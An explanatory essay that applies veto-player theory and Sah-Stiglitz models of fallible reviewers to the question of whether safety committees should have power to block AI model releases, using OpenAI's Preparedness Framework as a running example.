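# Veto player theory and the costs of adding safety vetoes to AI development

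## What a safety veto is and what it can cost

A safety veto is a power to stop an AI developer from training or releasing a model, on safety grounds, when others in the company want to go ahead. A team of testers, a board committee or a body outside the company could hold it. Some lawyers and researchers want to create new safety vetoes or strengthen developers' existing review bodies. Two older bodies of theory help in judging these proposals. Political scientists have studied how a government's ability to act changes when more people must agree to its decisions, and economists have studied how many reviewers an organisation should have when every reviewer sometimes makes mistakes.

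### One release decision

Suppose OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a new model nearly ready and its product teams want to sell it. The steps below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

First, automated evaluations estimate whether the model has reached a capability threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores count as a warning. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. If the automated scores leave doubt, testers can follow up with expert attacks or laboratory studies. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced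 OpenAI's first Critical finding, for the cybersecurity skills of a model named Astra.

Staff then write up the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model over a threshold, they add a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described how OpenAI's Preparedness team did the testing and reported upwards. OpenAI has since dissolved that team and passed its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents. The people who write these reports strongly influence what everyone above them knows, but they cannot stop a release. They would hold a veto only if the company required their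 signature before a release.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a different form of release. Among other things, it considers how much risk comparable models from other developers already pose. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead, may accept any remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. OpenAI said explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Requiring the group's consent instead would give it a veto.

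Even then, the chief executive would choose who held it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms. Caputo, writing about an earlier version of the framework with the same weakness, pointed out that the board relies on information from people the chief executive has picked. Caputo proposes protection from removal, board approval of appointments, and funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

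The board of directors comes last and may reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) has given the board's safety committee authority to delay a release. But a release does not require the board's agreement, so if the directors do nothing, the model goes out. If they act after the release, they can withdraw the model from sale, but they cannot undo what users have already done with it. They also cannot recall it if the company has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

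A veto could also apply much earlier in development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Two months before, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who could reject that documentation could veto the training run.

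OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has a firmer-looking rule that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The rule blocks a deployment only once someone finds that the risk is too high, and OpenAI refers back to the same chain of advisory group, chief executive and board for the details of who decides. Parts of that chain may change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would rework the Preparedness Framework.

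### Veto players, defaults and mistakes

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is whatever continues if the players don't agree, which for a release decision means the model stays unreleased. By this definition, OpenAI's chief executive is a veto player and the Safety Advisory Group is not, however much its advice influences decisions in practice. The board is harder to classify because it can act as a veto player only on releases it chooses to examine in time.

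Whether a committee's inaction is the cautious outcome depends on what the company's rules say happens without a decision. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to act and splits three to two over a new model. The model stays unreleased if the committee must approve each release, but goes out if the committee must vote to block it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board with too high a voting threshold or quorum may lean towards inaction.

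Reviewers can make two kinds of mistakes. A harmful release is one that someone should have stopped but nobody did. A wrongful block happens when a reviewer stops or delays a release that should have gone ahead, such as a harmless model that comes out six months late because of the review. A committee that refused everything would prevent every harmful release, so judging a veto requires knowing how many good releases it blocks as well as how many bad ones.

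### Advising, delaying, stopping

OpenAI uses the word "oversight" for the work of both its advisory group and its board committee, but the two have different powers. An adviser can only persuade. Advice still has some force when ignoring it has serious consequences, and Schuett and colleagues list several ways to create them: the advisers can publish their view or resign, and employees can threaten to leave.

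A power to delay can be weak or close to absolute, depending on who decides when the delay ends. A company can wait out a thirty-day hold. But OpenAI's committee may hold a release until "safety concerns are resolved", and if the committee itself judges when they are resolved, it can hold the release for as long as it likes.

A body has a full safety veto if a release cannot happen without its agreement. In practice, the strength of that veto depends on how easily the company can get round it. Schuett and colleagues write that a company can bind itself by contract to follow an external board, but that the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract. They think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, and senior managers can disband an internal board when they please. They also raise the possibility of letting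 the company's directors overrule the ethics board by a majority at least as large as the board's. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, whose powers covered posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models.

### Four costs

The most obvious drawback of a safety veto is delay, which forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Veto holders become overcautious when they expect blame for a harmful release but none for a wrongful block, so they refuse more than the risks warrant. Responsibility can also become diluted, with each reviewer checking less carefully because they believe someone else will catch what they miss. The last drawback is replacement, in which a rival releases a comparable system after the developer holds back its own, leaving the public with much the same risk.

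### The case for more vetoes

People who want stronger review tend to start from the failures of existing review. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wrote public-benefit aims into their unusual legal structures, and were unimpressed. Experts OpenAI had hired to keep its models safe resigned in May 2024, and Fan and Nguyen see their departures as a sign that the company's structure, in which a nonprofit oversees a business, was not working.

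Fan and Nguyen propose changing US state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the subject. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of public companies. The committee would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost money that startups would rather spend on building models, but they judge the burden "not too onerous". They give the committee no explicit veto, and its three members could be outvoted if the board had enough other directors.

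In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) call for an "institutional veto power", which they define as a formal authority to halt the later use or distribution of research when credible risks of weaponisation emerge. They are concerned with military use, abusive surveillance and breaches of international law, so ordinary product releases are mostly outside their scope. The veto would apply to the transfer and deployment of a system, but not to inquiry or publication. A group would make the decision using triggers set in advance, with appeals and protection against retaliation. They also want members of the communities most exposed to the harm to sit on veto bodies with the same decision-making power as the technical experts.

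Sahoo and colleagues mainly argue that many people handle a piece of research on its way to use, from the researcher to the funder to the procurement office, and each can say that stopping it was someone else's job. They add that ethics reviews create more paperwork without giving anyone the authority to refuse. In their small model, each of *n* actors bears 1/*n* of the responsibility, and the actors coordinate with probability α^(*n*−1), where α is the chance of coordination for each additional actor. The enforceable share of responsibility is therefore α^(*n*−1)/*n*, or about 13 per cent with their default values of six actors and α = 0.95. In the model, a binding veto raises this share to 100 per cent.

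That last figure is an assumption, however. Sahoo and colleagues set enforceability to one whenever a veto exists, and set restraint to the level the veto is supposed to enforce. None of their summary measures counts harmless uses that the veto blocked. The model does show why a single clear veto might concentrate responsibility that a long chain of advisers would spread among many people. It does not cover a second or third veto holder, each of whom could again leave the hard decision to the others.

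### The worry about vetocracy

The opposite complaint is about "vetocracy", a term the political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined. Rinehart (2024), in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, quotes his definition, "rule by veto", and blames vetocracy for blocking American homes, nuclear plants, wind farms, railways and hospital beds. Fukuyama's essay for The American Interest, *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), argues that checks and balances meant to restrain a strong executive ended up giving too many actors the means to stifle changes in policy.

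He takes one example, Oakland harbour, from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the port planned to dredge the harbour for a new class of larger container ships. The plan needed approval from at least four federal bodies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency, and from their Californian counterparts. Opponents sued over one proposal after another for disposing of the toxic material from the harbour floor, and the Environmental Protection Agency became passive in response to the lawsuits. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original estimated cost.

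The Oakland harbour story is good evidence that accumulated vetoes can delay a project by decades. It is weaker evidence that the vetoes were unjustified, since Fukuyama doesn't estimate the damage that the early disposal schemes would have done. He also attributes the trouble only partly to the number of people who could say no. He blames political polarisation and the habit of settling administrative questions by lawsuit too, and he accepts that the aims of regulation are often important. The harbour case also differs greatly from a company where one chief executive can overrule the safety advisers and approve a release.

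Still, some who favour stronger safety review share a little of this worry. Caputo concedes that independent safety teams would add friction and draw resources away from delivering the benefits of AI, but accepts these drawbacks as part of regulation. Schuett and colleagues think an extra layer of defence is generally desirable where catastrophe is possible, but add that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they come to rely on it.

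Adding a company's first veto is different from adding its tenth, so a general verdict for or against vetoes would not help much in designing one. A designer needs to know when one more veto would change what happens, and whether the change would be worth its drawbacks. Sometimes a new veto changes nothing because its holder's preferences lie among those of people who could already say no. Political scientists call this absorption.

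## When an added veto changes what can be decided

Absorption is part of a theory that the political scientist George Tsebelis developed to compare governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) complained that scholars kept comparing countries by paired types, such as presidential and parliamentary, and couldn't handle mixtures. He asked instead who must agree to a policy change and how far apart their preferences are. The same method works for a company deciding whether to release a model. It needs only a status quo, some people who can each refuse to change it, and an idea of what each of them wants.

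### Ideal points and winsets

Tsebelis represents possible decisions as points on a line or in a space. For a model release, one dimension could be how many people get access and another how strong the safeguards are. Each veto player has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to that point.

A player would accept any decision closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. These decisions lie inside a circle centered on the ideal point and passing through the status quo. With several veto players, a decision can pass only if it lies inside all their circles. This overlap is called the winset, and if it is empty, the status quo stays. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) uses the size of the winset as a rough measure of how much a system can change.

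Each new veto player adds a circle, which can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged but can never enlarge it, so more veto players protect the status quo. The distance between players also matters, and two who disagree strongly can block more than five who nearly agree. Two players with the same ideal point have the same circle, so the second has no effect. As they move apart, the overlap tends to narrow, and if the status quo lies directly between them, the circles only touch and nothing can pass.

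Tsebelis uses the European Community to show how the number of veto players affects decisions. Member governments had informally made unanimity the norm, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting (a threshold higher than half), and the members completed the single market within five years. Other things also changed in those years, so the case is better as an illustration of the theory than as proof of it.

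### The absorption rule

When policies vary along one dimension, the existing veto players absorb a new one (it doesn't change what can be decided) if its ideal point lies between two of theirs. In two dimensions, its ideal point must lie inside a rubber band stretched around all of theirs.

Tsebelis proves the rule by contradiction. Suppose the newcomer is inside the rubber band but blocks a proposal, X, that everyone else would accept. Draw a straight line halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the path between them. Each player prefers whichever of the two is on their side of this line, because it is closer. The existing players all accept X, so they are all on X's side, and so is the whole rubber band around them. The newcomer is inside the band and therefore also prefers X, which contradicts the assumption that the newcomer would block it.

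In France, the president can veto government ordinances by refusing to sign them. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, this veto is absorbed, meaning that it makes no practical difference. It was no longer absorbed when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, and he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority got around his veto by introducing the same measures as ordinary bills in parliament, where he had no veto.

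Absorption is less common than examples on a line suggest. If only two people hold vetoes, the rubber band is the straight segment between them. A third person who cares about something the first two hardly consider, such as biological misuse, will almost certainly be off that segment. The new veto then removes some options, though only a small share if the person is close to the segment.

### An example with a board, a chief executive and a committee

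A line can represent the possible releases of one model. The status quo is 0, where the model stays unreleased, and higher numbers mean wider access with fewer restrictions. The board's ideal point is 6, which might be sale to vetted businesses. The chief executive's is 8, sale to almost anyone. Both must agree to any release, and the chief executive decides which one to propose.

The board accepts anything between 0 and 12, because 12 is as far from 6 as 0 is. In general, a veto holder whose ideal point *p* is above the status quo *q* accepts everything from *q* to 2*p* − *q* (Cameron and McCarty 2004, *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*). By the same formula, the chief executive accepts anything up to 16, so the winset runs from 0 to 12. The chief executive proposes 8. The board prefers 6, but it agrees because it likes 8 better than no release.

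Now add a safety committee with a veto and an ideal point of *c*. It accepts anything between 0 and 2*c*.

| Committee's ideal point | What all three accept | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or more | 0 to 12, as before | 8 |
| From 4 up to 6 | 0 to 2*c* | 8 |
| Between 0 and 4 | 0 to 2*c* | 2*c* |
| 0 or below | Only the status quo | 0 |

The committee changes the outcome only if its ideal point is below 4, half the chief executive's. A committee at 5 is more cautious than anyone else with a veto, but it doesn't change the outcome, because it rules out only releases above 10, which nobody was going to propose.

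Strictly speaking, only a committee between 6 and 8 is absorbed. A committee above 8 also has no effect here, because it is keener to release the model than the other two are, but its veto would matter under a different status quo. Suppose the model is already on sale at 10, and the board and the chief executive both want tighter restrictions. A committee at 9.5 would refuse anything below 9, keeping the model more open than either of them wants.

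The example implies that a veto's effect depends partly on who appoints the committee. A board that fills a committee with people who share its views gets one near 6, which changes nothing, however strong its legal powers. A chief executive who appoints the members is likely to get one near 8. OpenAI's leadership picks the members of its Safety Advisory Group, so giving the group a veto might change few releases unless the company also changed who appoints it. Members can still surprise the people who chose them, especially when test results are alarming.

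Less obviously, the board can gain from a committee stricter than itself. With a committee at 3, the chief executive has to propose 6, which the board wanted but could not get alone. The board does better with any committee between 2 and 4 than with no committee. Below 2, the release becomes so restricted that the board would prefer 8. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) contains a similar result for large groups voting on an offer. Requiring unanimity often makes the voters better off because the proposer has to offer them more.

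These gains depend on the company having options between 0 and 8. If the only choice is 8 or nothing, a committee at 3 refuses and nothing is released, even though all three would have preferred a release at 5. Companies can usually narrow a release by limiting who gets access or what the model will do. Publishing a model's weights is much closer to all or nothing, so a committee with a veto over it is more likely to refuse outright.

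### How the committee votes

So far the committee has behaved like one person, but suppose it has five members, with ideal points of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The outcome then depends on the voting rule, even if the members' views stay the same. If approval takes three votes, a proposal passes whenever the members at 5, 7 and 9 accept it, so the committee behaves like a single player at 5 and the release goes ahead at 8. If approval takes four votes, the committee behaves like a player at 3, and the outcome is 6. If it takes all five, the outcome is 2. If the model is released unless four members vote to block it, the committee behaves like a player at 7 and is absorbed.

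Absences can have the same effect as a change of rules. Tsebelis points out that when a rule requires a majority of all members, every absence raises the share of votes needed among those present. If a third of a parliament is away, a proposal needs three quarters of the remaining votes. In the committee of five, if the members at 7 and 9 miss the meeting, all three remaining members must agree, and the outcome drops from 8 to 2.

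In more than one dimension, a committee that decides by majority is a little more flexible than any one person, because different majorities can form around different proposals. Tsebelis approximates such a committee with a point near its centre and a slightly enlarged circle. Much of the flexibility disappears if the same three members always vote together, because each of them then has a veto.

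### Why an unused veto can matter

The chief executive in the example gets 8 because the others can only accept or refuse. This idea goes back to *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which studied an agenda setter with a monopoly over the proposals voters see. The voters face a take-it-or-leave-it choice, so they can't hold out for the option they like best. If the safety committee at 3 made the proposals, it would offer 3, and the board and chief executive would accept. When the chief executive makes them, the outcome is 6. A committee that could draft release conditions would have more influence than one with the same veto and no power to propose.

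The agenda setter also has no reason to propose something that will fail. With a committee at 3, the chief executive proposes 6 and the committee approves. The minutes would show no refusals, even though the veto moved the release from 8 to 6. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can judge the strength of a veto from how often its holder uses it. But the minutes would also show no refusals if the committee had no influence. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the company would have proposed without the committee, perhaps from early drafts of the release plan.

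If everyone knows what everyone else wants, refusing the first offer in the hope of a better one doesn't help. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that, in this case, the proposer makes the same offer however many rounds of bargaining there are.

Actual refusals are more likely when the proposer misjudges the veto holder. Suppose the chief executive doesn't know whether the committee is at 3 or at 2. Either committee would accept 4, but only a committee at 3 would accept the wider release at 6. If the chief executive's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from 8, proposing 6 is worth the risk when the chance that the committee is at 3 is more than two in three. If the committee turns out to be at 2, the company has no release, even though a narrower plan would have passed.

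An override, such as the one Schuett and colleagues considered for company directors, weakens a veto. In Cameron and McCarty's model, a proposal passes under an override rule if either the veto holder or the last person needed for the override prefers it to the status quo. If the committee is at 3 and the last director needed for the override is at 5, the chief executive gets 8 despite the committee's veto power.

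#### What the veto holder knows

A real safety committee may be unsure of its own ideal point, since that depends on how dangerous the AI model is. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models a veto holder in this position, who accepts anything up to twice its *expected* ideal point. A proposer who controls the evidence can therefore shift what the veto holder will accept. If a reassuring test report moves the committee's estimate from 3 to 4, the chief executive can get 8 accepted instead of 6. If the estimate is already 4 or more, the chief executive gains nothing by revealing evidence. The exact rule holds only if the veto holder's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal point, but the proposer's influence over the estimate is a reason to let the committee order its own tests.

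A committee that can't evaluate a proposal at all has a different problem, which is that it has to wonder why the proposer chose it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable policies and puts one of them to a responder. In the main example there are eight policies, and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to judge the proposal. The proposer offers something good for both sides 84 per cent of the time, yet the responder accepts only 34 per cent of proposals. A responder who can't judge the proposal approves it just 17 per cent of the time, because always approving would invite the proposer to cheat.

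Both sides would do better if chance picked the policy instead of the proposer. Offering the responder a menu of policies can also help, though Ali and colleagues found that a narrow menu may make acceptance even less likely. The result means that a committee without the expertise or access to check a developer's release plan can veto many good releases. The committee's suspicion is justified, so telling it to be less cautious would not prevent these refusals.

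#### Better proposals

A veto can also lead the proposer to put in more work. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) models rival politicians who can spend effort on improving a proposal in ways that everyone values. Moderate veto players make the rivals compete less, which is bad for people in the centre. Somewhat extreme ones can push the side that dislikes the status quo to write moderate, high-quality proposals. With very extreme ones, nobody writes a proposal, and gridlock follows. The absorption rule also holds in this model, so extra veto players between the outermost two make no difference.

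At an AI developer, quality in this sense would be safeguards that reduce risk without making the AI system less useful. A committee that would refuse the company's first plan but accept a better one gives the company a reason to build such safeguards. However, the theoretical model assumes that the veto holder can recognise quality, which an uninformed committee can't do.

### Counting the veto players at a developer

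To count veto players, Tsebelis first lists everyone whose agreement the formal rules require. If a stable faction controls one of the bodies on the list, he then replaces that body with the faction's members. Finally, he removes anyone whom the other veto players absorb.

For a release at OpenAI, the veto players are the chief executive and, when it chooses to step in, the board. Tsebelis leaves powers that only delay a decision out of the basic theory, though he notes that the British House of Lords could kill bills by delaying them until an election. A developer worried about rivals is also short of time, so the power to hold a release for a few months may matter nearly as much as a veto.

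The formal rules also leave out people who can make a decision too damaging to carry through. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. As Gadinis (2026) recounts in a set of law lectures, more than 700 employees revolted, Microsoft threatened to hire them, and Altman got the job back. No company rule required the consent of the staff or of Microsoft, a major investor, but in practice they were veto players for that decision.

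Staff have used the same kind of power against their own managers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, analysed the dispute over military AI in the United States as a game with three veto players: employees, company management and the government. Most AI researchers did not work on autonomous weapons, and changing that status quo required all three to agree. Belfield suggests that management and government had thought they were the only two players. Then in April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew it.

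Belfield attributes the staff's power mainly to scarcity. AI companies depended on highly skilled people who were hard to replace and could easily find work elsewhere. He cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of tech workers overall. But he expected the supply of trained people to grow, which could weaken the staff's position, and he wasn't sure staff would stay united. Employee letters against contracts with US immigration agencies had less clear results than the Maven letter. Staff therefore seem to have an unreliable veto, which they can use only when enough of them care about the same decision.

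Investors' power is harder to assess. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for raising billions from profit-seeking investors while letting self-appointed guardians of the mission decide how much profit to give up. On this account, investors have too little control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, argues nearly the opposite, that limits on shareholders don't stop the drift towards profit because "superstakeholders" with large stakes in future profits push the companies that way.

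The line example suggests how both could be partly right. Investors gain nothing from a veto over releases if they want a release at least as much as the chief executive does. They have influence when someone tries to restrict a model already on sale or replace a chief executive who is making money. An analyst therefore has to count veto players separately for each kind of decision.

### A veto protects whatever the default is

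Tsebelis declines to say whether having many veto players is good. People should want the status quo to be hard to change if they like it and easy to change if they don't. He calls this a tautology and says he is surprised how often people ignore it.

A veto over releases preserves the default that a model stays unreleased, which makes the veto look like a safety measure even when releasing the model would be safer. For example, if the new model would replace an older one that is easier to misuse, blocking it leaves the older one on sale. After a release, the default is that the model stays available, and anyone whose consent the company needs to withdraw it can block the withdrawal. Vetoes over changes to safety rules also preserve the existing rules. If a committee had to approve every change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it could stop the company from weakening the tests, but others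 with the same power could stop the company from fixing outdated ones.

When rules are hard to change, the people who interpret them gain power. Tsebelis argues that this happens with courts, because a legislature with more veto players is less likely to agree to overturn a judge's reading of a law. If a developer has many vetoes over its safety framework, the staff who decide what counts as "High" capability might end up making much of the policy.

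Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, adds that favouring the status quo can stop a society from learning whether an innovation is good. An unreleased model produces no evidence about how the public would use it. Manski explores trying different options on different groups and adjusting as results come in. A staged release is a version of this, and it gives a cautious committee an option between full release and none.

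One response to the tautology is to use different rules for different decisions. Tsebelis notes that some countries require wide agreement where they want stability and let a single body decide where they need speed. Similarly, a developer could require several people to agree to a release but let any one of them shut the model down in an emergency. However, this arrangement doesn't account for how people behave when they know a decision may be hard to undo.

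### When circumstances change and the default does not

The consequences of releasing or withholding a model can change even when the decision stays the same. A rival may publish a similar model, so that withholding protects fewer people, or researchers may discover a new way to misuse a model already on sale. The first event might move the committee's ideal point from 3 to 5, and the outcome from 6 to 8. If the veto holders reconsidered each decision on its merits, they would respond to such changes whenever they all agreed on the response.

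Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, showed why they might not. In their model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies. The current policy stays in force until both agree to switch, and each player's preferences change with circumstances. Each knows that if they switch today, the other may later veto switching back. So each sometimes votes against a change that both currently want, to keep the default that would suit them in a future disagreement.

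The effect can be large. In one numerical example, both players favour the same policy on average, though one of them only barely. Their actual preferences conflict in 34 per cent of periods, but they vote against each other in 77 per cent. The more often the players expect to disagree, the more they care about the default, which in turn makes them disagree more often. The published version, *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), reports that even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

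A safety committee would face this problem if a release needed its approval but it could not reverse the release later without the chief executive's consent. It might refuse to approve a model it considers safe today, in case next month's evidence is worse. The chief executive might also refuse to suspend a model for a few weeks, for fear that the committee would never allow its return.

Absorption still partly holds here. When Dziuda and Loeper extend the model to many players ranked along a line, only two pivotal players determine the outcome, and those between them have no effect. But a new veto holder further out than the existing ones now makes change harder both because one more person has to agree and because the two pivotal players defend their preferred defaults harder. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) concludes that earlier models underestimated how much checks and balances slow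 change.

The same reasoning weakens the case for making a model easy to stop and hard to restart. Dziuda and Loeper give an example with three players, in which two votes are enough to switch to policy R but switching back to L takes all three. With simple majorities in both directions, L would be in force 69 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity to return to L would cut that to 55 per cent if everyone voted on current preferences, but raises it to 99.96 per cent when players look ahead. The middle player, who leans towards L, almost never agrees to try R because getting back would be so hard. If R is a pause and L is continued sale, the strict rule for ending pauses means that they almost never happen.

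These figures come from parameters chosen to show the effect, and the players in the model can't trade favours, though colleagues in a company can. A chief executive could win the committee's consent by promising more testing staff or a firm date for a second review. That should reduce the problem if the committee believes the promise.

Dziuda and Loeper propose preventing each decision from becoming the default for the next one. In their model, players who face a fixed default vote for what they currently prefer. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, work this way, and 24 US states have such laws for public agencies. A developer could likewise let each approval expire after six months, so that the committee would not need the chief executive's consent to end a release that had gone badly. The default has to be sensible, because a fixed default that suits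 only some circumstances can be worse than having no fixed default. It also has to be enforceable. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but an expiry date on published weights would have no effect.

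## How another reviewer changes the mix of mistakes

In the examples so far, a committee blocked a release because it wanted something different from the chief executive. Suppose instead that everyone in the company wants to release safe models and hold back harmful ones, but nobody can reliably tell which is which. A new veto then blocks some harmful models that the existing check missed, but also some safe models that had already passed.

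### Two approvals instead of one

Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), worked out when this exchange is worth making. The two economists described an organisation that accepts or rejects a stream of projects, using five quantities:

- *a* is the share of projects that are good, so 1 − *a* is the share that are bad.
- *x*₁ is the average gain from carrying out a good project.
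- *x*₂ is the average loss from carrying out a bad one.
- *p*₁ is the probability that a reviewer approves a good project.
- *p*₂ is the probability that a reviewer approves a bad project. It is lower than *p*₁, since reviewers do better than chance, but it is above zero.

For an AI developer, a good project is releasing a safe model and a bad one is releasing a harmful model.

With a single reviewer, the average project is worth *a*·*x*₁·*p*₁ − (1 − *a*)·*x*₂·*p*₂. If two reviewers must both approve, and each judges independently, the chance of approval falls from *p*₁ to *p*₁² for a good project and from *p*₂ to *p*₂² for a bad one. Subtracting the old value from the new one shows that the extra approval pays when

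(1 − *a*)·*x*₂·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > *a*·*x*₁·*p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

The left side is the loss avoided on bad projects, and the right side is the gain given up on good ones. The new reviewer changes the outcome only when the existing reviewer says yes and the new one says no, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*).

Sah and Stiglitz compared requiring both reviewers to approve with requiring only one to approve, but the condition is the same. They explain it by considering projects on which the reviewers disagree. If those projects are worth carrying out on average, the organisation should go ahead with them, so there is no point in requiring the second approval.

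### A hundred candidate releases

Some invented numbers show how demanding the condition can be. A developer has 100 models up for release, 95 safe and 5 harmful. Each reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of harmful ones. The company's test team already has a veto, so on average 85.5 safe models and 1 harmful model get through.

A safety committee now gets a veto too, and its judgements are as accurate as the test team's and independent of them. On average, it stops 0.8 of the one remaining harmful release, but it also blocks 8.55 more safe ones. The committee is therefore worth having only if a harmful release does more than 10.7 times as much harm as a safe release does good (8.55 divided by 0.8).

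| Vetoes | Harmful models released | Safe models blocked | Cost of a harmful release, in gains from a safe one, above which the latest veto pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 18.1 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 25.7 | 48 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 32.7 | 216 |

Each further veto multiplies the cost ratio needed to justify the next one by 4.5, which is *p*₁ divided by *p*₂. Earlier reviewers block most of the harmful models, so later reviewers see almost only safe ones and still refuse a tenth of them. Improving the existing check has a similar effect. If the test team let through only 5 per cent of harmful models instead of 20, adding the committee would be worthwhile only above a cost ratio of about 43.

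The committee's threshold depends heavily on the share of candidates that are harmful. It drops from 10.7 to 2.25 if 80 in 100 models are safe, and rises to about 56 if 99 are. A developer would need a rough estimate of this share to use the formula, and the share would probably differ between a minor update and a model with new capabilities in biology.

The damage from a harmful release is also an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 99 harmful releases in 100 each do about as much damage as a safe release does good, and the other does 2,000 times as much. The average damage is then about 21 times the good a safe release does. That is enough to justify the committee's veto but not a third one, though neither would be justified if every harmful release were typical. People who disagree about the committee's veto may do so because they judge the rare disasters differently.

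### When a refusal is only a delay

The committee's threshold of 10.7 applies if a wrongful block destroys the whole value of the release. Often, though, the company changes something, gathers more evidence and releases the model a few months later. If the model would have been useful for two years before a successor replaced it, a six-month delay loses a quarter of its value, and the threshold falls to 2.7. With a two-month delay it falls to 0.9, so the committee would be worth having even if a harmful release did slightly less damage than a safe one did good.

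This assumes that the harmful models stay off the market or return only after the company has fixed them. If the company keeps asking until the committee says yes, a harmful model gets another chance of being approved each time. The reasoning also leaves out the time spent reviewing models that are approved. Sah and Stiglitz list this delay among their basic model's omissions, since more levels of approval slow decisions.

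The committee's review time can matter more than its refusals. If it needs a month for every model, the 77 safe models it approves each lose a twenty-fourth of their value, for a total loss equal to the value of 3.2 safe releases. The 8.55 safe models it refuses each come out six months late, which loses the value of only 2.1. Together, these losses put the threshold at 6.7. A company could lower the threshold more by speeding up reviews than by making the committee more lenient. For example, it could let the committee start work while the test team is still finishing.

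### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the committee's mistakes are independent of the test team's. If the committee only reads the team's report and agrees with it, it blocks no additional models, harmful or safe, and adds only salaries and delay. This is the equivalent of absorption for reviewers who make errors.

Partial copying is particularly harmful when two reviewers miss some of the same dangers but worry about different harmless things. Suppose both bodies use the same laboratory study, and half of the harmful models that the test team misses are dangerous in a way that the study cannot detect. The committee then stops only 0.4 harmful releases. If it still makes its own mistakes about safe models, it blocks 8.55 of those as before, and the threshold doubles to 21.

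A specialist can reverse the result. Suppose a reviewer examines only one danger that the test team hardly understands, catches 95 per cent of the harmful models that got past the team, and refuses 1 per cent of the safe ones. This veto stops 0.95 harmful releases and blocks 0.86 safe ones, so it is worth adding under almost any plausible estimate of the harm. Specialists are also likely to avoid absorption, but their advantage in the error model comes from knowing something the others don't.

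Reviewers who share responsibility may check less carefully, which can cancel the gain from a second veto. If each reviewer lets through 45 per cent of harmful models instead of 20, the two together let through about 20 per cent (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one careful reviewer working alone. Experiments can test whether reviewers become that much less careful.

### Committees that can outvote a doubter

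A company that hires more reviewers can put them on one committee that decides by vote, so that no member can stop a release alone. If the committee has three members of the same accuracy as before and needs two votes to release a model, it makes 0.52 harmful releases and 2.7 wrongful blocks per 100 candidates. Both figures are lower than the test team's 1 and 9.5. Three separate vetoes would cut harmful releases further, to 0.04, but would block almost 26 safe models.

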